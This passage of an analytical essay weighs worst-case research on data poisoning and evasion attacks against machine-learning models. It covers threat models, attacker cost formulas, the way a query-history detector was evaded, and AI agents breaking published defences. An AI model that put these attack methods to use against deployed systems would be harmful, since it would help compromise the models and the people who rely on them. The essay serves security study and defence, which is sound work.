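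| The attacker can place only a few examples | Often fail, as 100 documents did | Can succeed with a single image if the attacker knows the feature extractor |
| Somebody else assigns the labels, and the attacker wants an error on one unaltered image | Usually fail | Makes the attack possible, if the attacker knows or can approximate the model |
| An automatic filter removes unusual examples | Likely to fail if they stand out | Can get past the filter if the attacker plans for it and knows the data well |

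## Does worst-case research prepare defenders for more capable attackers?

Researchers who study worst-case attackers can accept that most poisoners use crude methods and still argue that defenders should prepare for more capable ones. Critics reply that this preparation takes a lot of resources and often protects against attackers who don't exist. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on the resources each kind of attack requires, which AI may be changing.

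### Relying on the attacker's ignorance

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. Only the key should need to be secret, because users can easily replace it. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to many other systems. For a spam filter, it implies that a defence against poisoning should still work when the spammer knows the training algorithm and the rules for discarding suspicious emails. Such details leak when employees change jobs or intruders steal them, and some companies publish them, as Google did with Magika.

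An experiment on evasion shows the risk of ignoring this principle. An attacker searching for an image that a model misclassifies usually sends it many nearly identical images in a row. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector that compared each new image with the last 50 and raised an alarm if two were too similar. It caught a gradient-based attack in 93 of 100 trials. When the attacker put 35 rounds of harmless images between attack rounds, the detector still caught the attack in 75. But when the attacker sent enough harmless images to push the earlier ones out of the detector's memory, the attack succeeded almost every time. The defence had worked mainly because the attacker didn't know how many images the detector stored.

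Eykholt and colleagues instead concluded from this that even a defence that only slows attackers down gives the company time to respond. An attacker who guesses too low sets off the alarm, and one who guesses too high makes unnecessary queries. Eykholt and colleagues also think researchers too readily assume that attackers know how a private system works, because finding this out is a demanding part of any real attack.

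Kerckhoffs's principle only partly answers this objection, because it allows the defender to keep a key secret, while a poisoning study that gives the attacker the whole training set, the model and the defences leaves nothing secret. But the principle limits which secrets a company should rely on. A company could use the length of the detector's memory as a key if it changed the length often and at random, but it couldn't use a training set copied from public websites, because the attacker can copy the same sites.

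### Setting a limit on the damage

Another argument is that worst-case research can show how much damage is possible. In the earlier example with one number, five poisoned points at the filter's limit of 15 moved the boundary from 5 to 5.36. If outsiders can add at most five points, no attacker can move the boundary further, whatever they know, so the designer can promise that the classifier will still assign a 6 to class B.

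If outsiders could add twenty points, the limit would be 6.25 and the designer could no longer give that guarantee. In this case, restricting how many points outsiders can add protects the classifier better than keeping the filter's rules secret.

Researchers can rarely prove a useful limit like this for a large neural network. They usually attack the model as hard as they can and report the damage, but somebody else may later find a more damaging attack. Critics can therefore fairly object that most worst-case studies don't establish the worst case. For example, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that later work showed more than thirty published defences against evasion to be ineffective.

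Such studies can still show that a defence doesn't work. The designers of those thirty defences had presumably tested them, but not severely enough. A defence that survives a strong attack deserves more trust than one tested only against weak attacks, even without a proof. But neither a proof nor a test shows how likely an attack is, which a company with a limited budget also needs to know.

### Attacks that nobody notices

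Lists of incidents leave out attacks that succeeded without anyone noticing. This could make optimized poisons look rarer than they are, because attackers can use optimization to hide a poison. Suppose, with invented figures, that victims notice half of all crude poisons but only 1% of optimized ones. If attackers planted 100 of each, the public record would contain about 50 crude cases and one optimized case. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reported poisons that survive data filtering, so some may be very hard to remove.

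This argument can be used to excuse any lack of evidence. If known cases are taken as evidence that attackers are dangerous, and a lack of cases as evidence that they are skilful, nothing could count against the threat. Crude poisons can also go unnoticed. A company may never find out that a labeller made mistakes on purpose, and 250 crude documents are easy to miss among billions. The possibility of hidden attacks is therefore a reason to think that poisoning in general is more common than it looks, but a weaker reason to think that optimized poisoning is.

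The absence of a known criminal case is still good evidence against widespread use of optimized poisons, unless discovery is extremely unlikely. If each poison had a 1% chance of discovery, the probability that 300 of them would all stay hidden would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For 3,000 poisons, it would be practically zero. With a 10% chance of discovery, even 30 poisons would all stay hidden only about 4% of the time. However, the lack of known cases can't rule out a small number of careful attacks on valuable targets.

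A company could replace these invented figures with measurements by planting harmless test poisons of both kinds in a copy of its data and counting how many its filters and staff caught. It would need someone who knows how to make good optimized poisons, so worst-case research would have a practical use here.

### What attackers do when simple methods fail

Attackers may also improve once defenders block the simple methods. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies have no immediate need for models that resist sophisticated attacks. But they expect attacks on the models themselves to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security.

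A defense that Raff and colleagues recommend could push attackers toward more powerful attacks. When a company labels an example, it can compute a digital signature from the example and its label together. If someone later changes either one, the signature no longer matches. This stops an intruder from flipping labels in stored data, and companies already use similar signatures for other purposes. But an attacker can still alter an image before anyone labels it. Raff and colleagues point out that this takes a more powerful attack, such as feature collision or gradient matching, because the label will be correct.

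The main objection to this argument is that an attacker who can no longer use one simple method will probably look for another simple one, such as getting a job as a labeller. Raff and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. Researchers have worried that an attacker could subtly alter a scan so that a model misdiagnoses cancer, but anyone with enough access to change the scan unnoticed could more easily change the patient's written record. Spam filters have also improved steadily since the early 2000s, and as far as anyone knows, spammers responded with padded messages and mass false reports, neither of which requires computing gradients.

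Supporters of worst-case research can reply that good defences take years to develop, so waiting for the first known attack would be risky. The delay matters more for poisoning than for evasion. A company can block a new evasion trick as soon as it learns of it, but by the time it learns of a poisoning attack, the poisoned data may already be in its archives and in several of its models. This is a good reason to start research early, but a weaker reason for every company to pay for the resulting defences now.

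### The cost of preparing for the wrong attacker

Eykholt and colleagues argue that permissive threat models, which give the attacker a lot of knowledge and access, have held back useful defences. In their view, reviewers accept attack papers with generous assumptions but expect a defence to be nearly perfect, even against attacks nobody has invented yet. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences against evasion at two leading security conferences in 2023.

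The count doesn't prove that reviewers are unfair, because good defences may be harder to produce than good attacks. An attack paper needs only one method that works, while a defence has to withstand every method. Eykholt and colleagues know this argument but think it ignores the limits that real attackers face.

Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a 2023 paper in which a hospital employee wants to read a patient's records without triggering a model that detects suspicious access. The attack requires full knowledge of the model. Even in an easier version, the employee must know roughly 30% of the week's access requests, or nearly 25,000. They estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 requests in a week. Someone in the IT department might know the rest, but that person could probably bypass the model altogether.

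Defences designed for such attackers can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs and require far more computation. The usual protection against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on examples of attacks. In a test by Eykholt and colleagues, this raised a model's accuracy under a gradient-based attack from 2% to 52%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photos from 93% to 83%. Raff and colleagues say adversarial training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

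Raff and colleagues use a simple formula to decide when such a model is worthwhile. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, q the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model resistant. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the resistant one does as well on attacks as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same and training is free, the resistant model is better when:

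> z < A × q

For a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy from adversarial training is 0.95 percentage points. In the test by Eykholt and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten points and gave incomplete protection. With those results, attacks would have to make up about 18% of all inputs before the benefit of adversarial training outweighed the loss.

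The conclusion changes if a successful attack costs much more than an ordinary mistake. In Raff and colleagues' example, a fraudster who gets a loan moves the money abroad, while an honest customer who was lent money by mistake might return it. If each successful attack cost 100 times as much as an ordinary error, adversarial training in the same test would be worthwhile once attacks made up about 0.2% of inputs. They therefore make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many other businesses use.

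They are more dismissive of poisoning than of evasion. They put the probability of a poisoning attack on a typical company at close to zero. They call such attacks "unrealistic", or "impractical" if the attacker needs full knowledge. They searched for real cases of poisoning by attackers without full knowledge and found none.

But they excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay, so their search is weak evidence about crude poisoning, which is what most known poisoners have done. They also cite the study of Fawkes by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues as evidence that poisoning often fails. In that study, the company could defeat the poison by waiting for a better model. But a company that doesn't suspect poisoning may have no reason to look for a better model, and its next model could learn from the same poisoned data.

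Some companies have deployed defences against sophisticated attacks. Google deployed a stronger version of Magika, and Raff and colleagues report that the antivirus product Cylance adopted similar protection after researchers found a way to fool it. Some defences also need very little computation, such as having the server limit the size of each update in federated learning.

Eykholt and colleagues warn that poisoning defences such as filters and special training methods may make a model less accurate for minority groups, whose data can look unusual. They recommend more work on recovery, and point to a 2022 method for tracing an attack back to the poisoned examples after it has happened. Tracing would avoid some of the drawbacks of prevention, but it only helps if someone notices the attack.

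### When would an attacker pay for optimization?

A similar calculation from the attacker's side shows when worst-case research addresses a likely threat. Let B be what the attacker gains from a success, p the probability of success and c the cost of trying. The average profit from one attempt is Bp − c. Writing o for an optimized attack and c for a crude one, the attacker does better with optimization when:

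> B(p_o − p_c) > c_o − c_c

The left side is the extra gain from a higher chance of success, and the right side is the extra cost. Suppose an optimized poison works 60% of the time and costs $20,000, mostly for expert labour, while a crude one works 30% of the time and costs $100. Optimization raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points for an extra $19,900, so it is the better choice only if success is worth more than about $66,300 to the attacker.

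The table shows what happens if the victim adds a filter that stops most crude poisons, and if new tools then make optimization cheaper. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | p_o | p_c | c_o | c_c | Optimization beats the crude method when B is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.6 | 0.3 | $20,000 | $100 | about $66,300 |
| Filter against crude poisons | 0.6 | 0.02 | $20,000 | $100 | about $34,300 |
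| Same filter and cheaper tools | 0.6 | 0.02 | $1,000 | $100 | about $1,550 |

In the last row, an attack is profitable only if B is above about $1,670 ($1,000 divided by 0.6). At $1,600, an optimized attack would lose $40 on average and a crude one $68, so a sensible attacker would attempt neither.

With the filter, a crude attack is profitable only when success is worth more than $5,000, up from about $330, so many small-time attackers give up. But the filter also gives attackers with between $34,300 and $66,300 to gain a reason to switch to optimization. This supports the argument that attackers improve when simple methods fail, though only for valuable targets.

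The result depends on whether the filter also stops optimized poisons. If it cut their success rate from 60% to 30%, the threshold would rise to about $71,100, higher than before the company installed the filter. A company can't know how much the filter lowers that rate unless someone tests it with poisons designed to get past it. Worst-case research can therefore provide an estimate that a designer needs even for an ordinary cost calculation.

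Crude methods are more attractive to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Without a filter, three independent crude attempts would succeed at least once 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) and cost $300. With the filter, reaching 60% would take 46 attempts and cost $4,600, which is much less than a $20,000 optimized attack but more than a $1,000 one. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because a filter that removes a poison once will probably remove it again. Each attempt also gives the victim another chance to notice, and the attacker may have to wait months for the next round of training.

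Apruzzese and colleagues recommended including costs in threat models, but few researchers have measured them. Some people, such as artists who download a free program, pay almost nothing for optimization. In the model, attackers also know their chances of success. A real poisoner may have little idea whether the poison will work, and so may choose a cheap method even when an expensive one is the better choice under the formula.

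### Is AI making optimized attacks cheaper?

If expert labour is the main cost of an optimized attack, an AI system that can do the expert's work could greatly reduce c_o. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work for evasion attacks. They gave the agents the code for 51 versions of published defences and 24 simplified defences from a training course, and asked them to write attacks. An attack counted as successful if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

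Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, did best on the published defences. It got 31 of the 51 running in the required form, obtained gradients from 22 and successfully attacked 11, or 21%. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. For example, no AI model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

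The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the AI model. The cheapest model broke about one in eight of the published defences, so each success cost roughly $4. These figures exclude the researchers' work in building the agent, but they only had to build it once.

Success rates rose quickly. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the published defences on its own, and a combination of agents broke 37%. They broke 87% of the simplified ones. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones at attacking language models. It recommends automated tests of this kind as a minimum standard for evaluating defences. AI models have improved since these tests, so the results probably understate what an attacker could do now.

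None of these tests involved poisoning. The agents had the defended model's code and could check their progress immediately, which poisoners can seldom do. AI could help write the code for a poison, but that may be easier than getting the poison into the training data. Gradient matching took only a few hours of computing in 2020, yet criminals have rarely used it, which suggests that something other than computing time discouraged them.

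Reported real attacks have been less dramatic than the laboratory tests. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that AI agents had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the agency found that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

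This supports the critics' view of motive, because attackers who gained a powerful new tool in AI used it to do familiar things faster. Similarly, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

However, the evidence covers only a few months and concerns attacks on computer systems in general. The agency was also more worried a week later, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The test measured the models' abilities and did not cover how criminals have used them.

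In the cost model, AI can make optimization worthwhile for more attackers even if it also makes crude attacks cheaper. Suppose the victim has no filter and AI cuts both costs by 95%, to $1,000 for an optimized attack and $5 for a crude one. The difference falls from $19,900 to $995, and the threshold from about $66,300 to $3,300, so many more attackers would gain from optimization. But AI also makes it cheaper to break into a company's computers. An intruder who can write directly to the training set may be able to control the labels and add plenty of crude poison, so cheaper break-ins could reduce the need for optimized poison.

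Defenders can use the same AI tools to test their own systems, with the advantage that they know the model and the data and can run an attack as often as they like without raising an alarm. Cheap worst-case tests also weaken the complaint that such research wastes money, although a company still has to pay to fix any problems it finds.

### Testing against several kinds of attacker

Many people on both sides accept the compromise of testing each defence against several attackers and stating what each attacker knows and can do. Researchers who design attacks have also asked for more realism. In *Adversarial attacks that matter* (2021), Carlini urged colleagues to attack real systems under realistic threat models. Raff and colleagues want researchers to develop more realistic tests while continuing laboratory work on worst-case attackers, because they consider that laboratory work scientifically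 valuable even if no real attack ever occurs.

For poisoning, "white-box" and "black-box" are too vague to describe these attackers. Cinà and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into three parts: the training data, the model, and the inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. They found that some attacks depend on knowing those exact inputs, although earlier papers had not said so. Researchers should therefore state what the attacker knows about each part, how much data the attacker can change, and whether the attacker controls the labels.

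A test plan for a spam filter might look like this, with invented limits:

| Attacker | Knows | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Group of spammers | That the filter learns from users' reports | Reports from 1,000 accounts |
| Skilled outsider | The type of filter, and a sample of similar mail | 0.1% of the training emails, but not their labels |
| Insider | The filter, its training data and its defences | 1% of the training emails and their labels |

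The researcher would try both crude and optimized poisons for each attacker, as far as that attacker's knowledge allows. The cost model depends on the difference between the two success rates, p_o − p_c, which few studies provide. If crude poisons work as well as optimized ones for the insider, for example, the company should spend its money on access control and checking labels.

The results would also help companies with different risks choose different defences. A small firm might accept a filter that fails only against the insider, and rely on permissions and background checks to prevent insider attacks. A large email provider has more to lose and many more employees, so it might not accept that filter.

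This approach takes more work with each extra attacker, and researchers have little evidence about real poisoners to help them decide which attackers are realistic. They could also choose attackers that make their defence look good. To prevent this, they could state the attackers before running the tests and always include one who knows how the defence works. A test without such an attacker would have missed the weakness in Eykholt and colleagues' detector.
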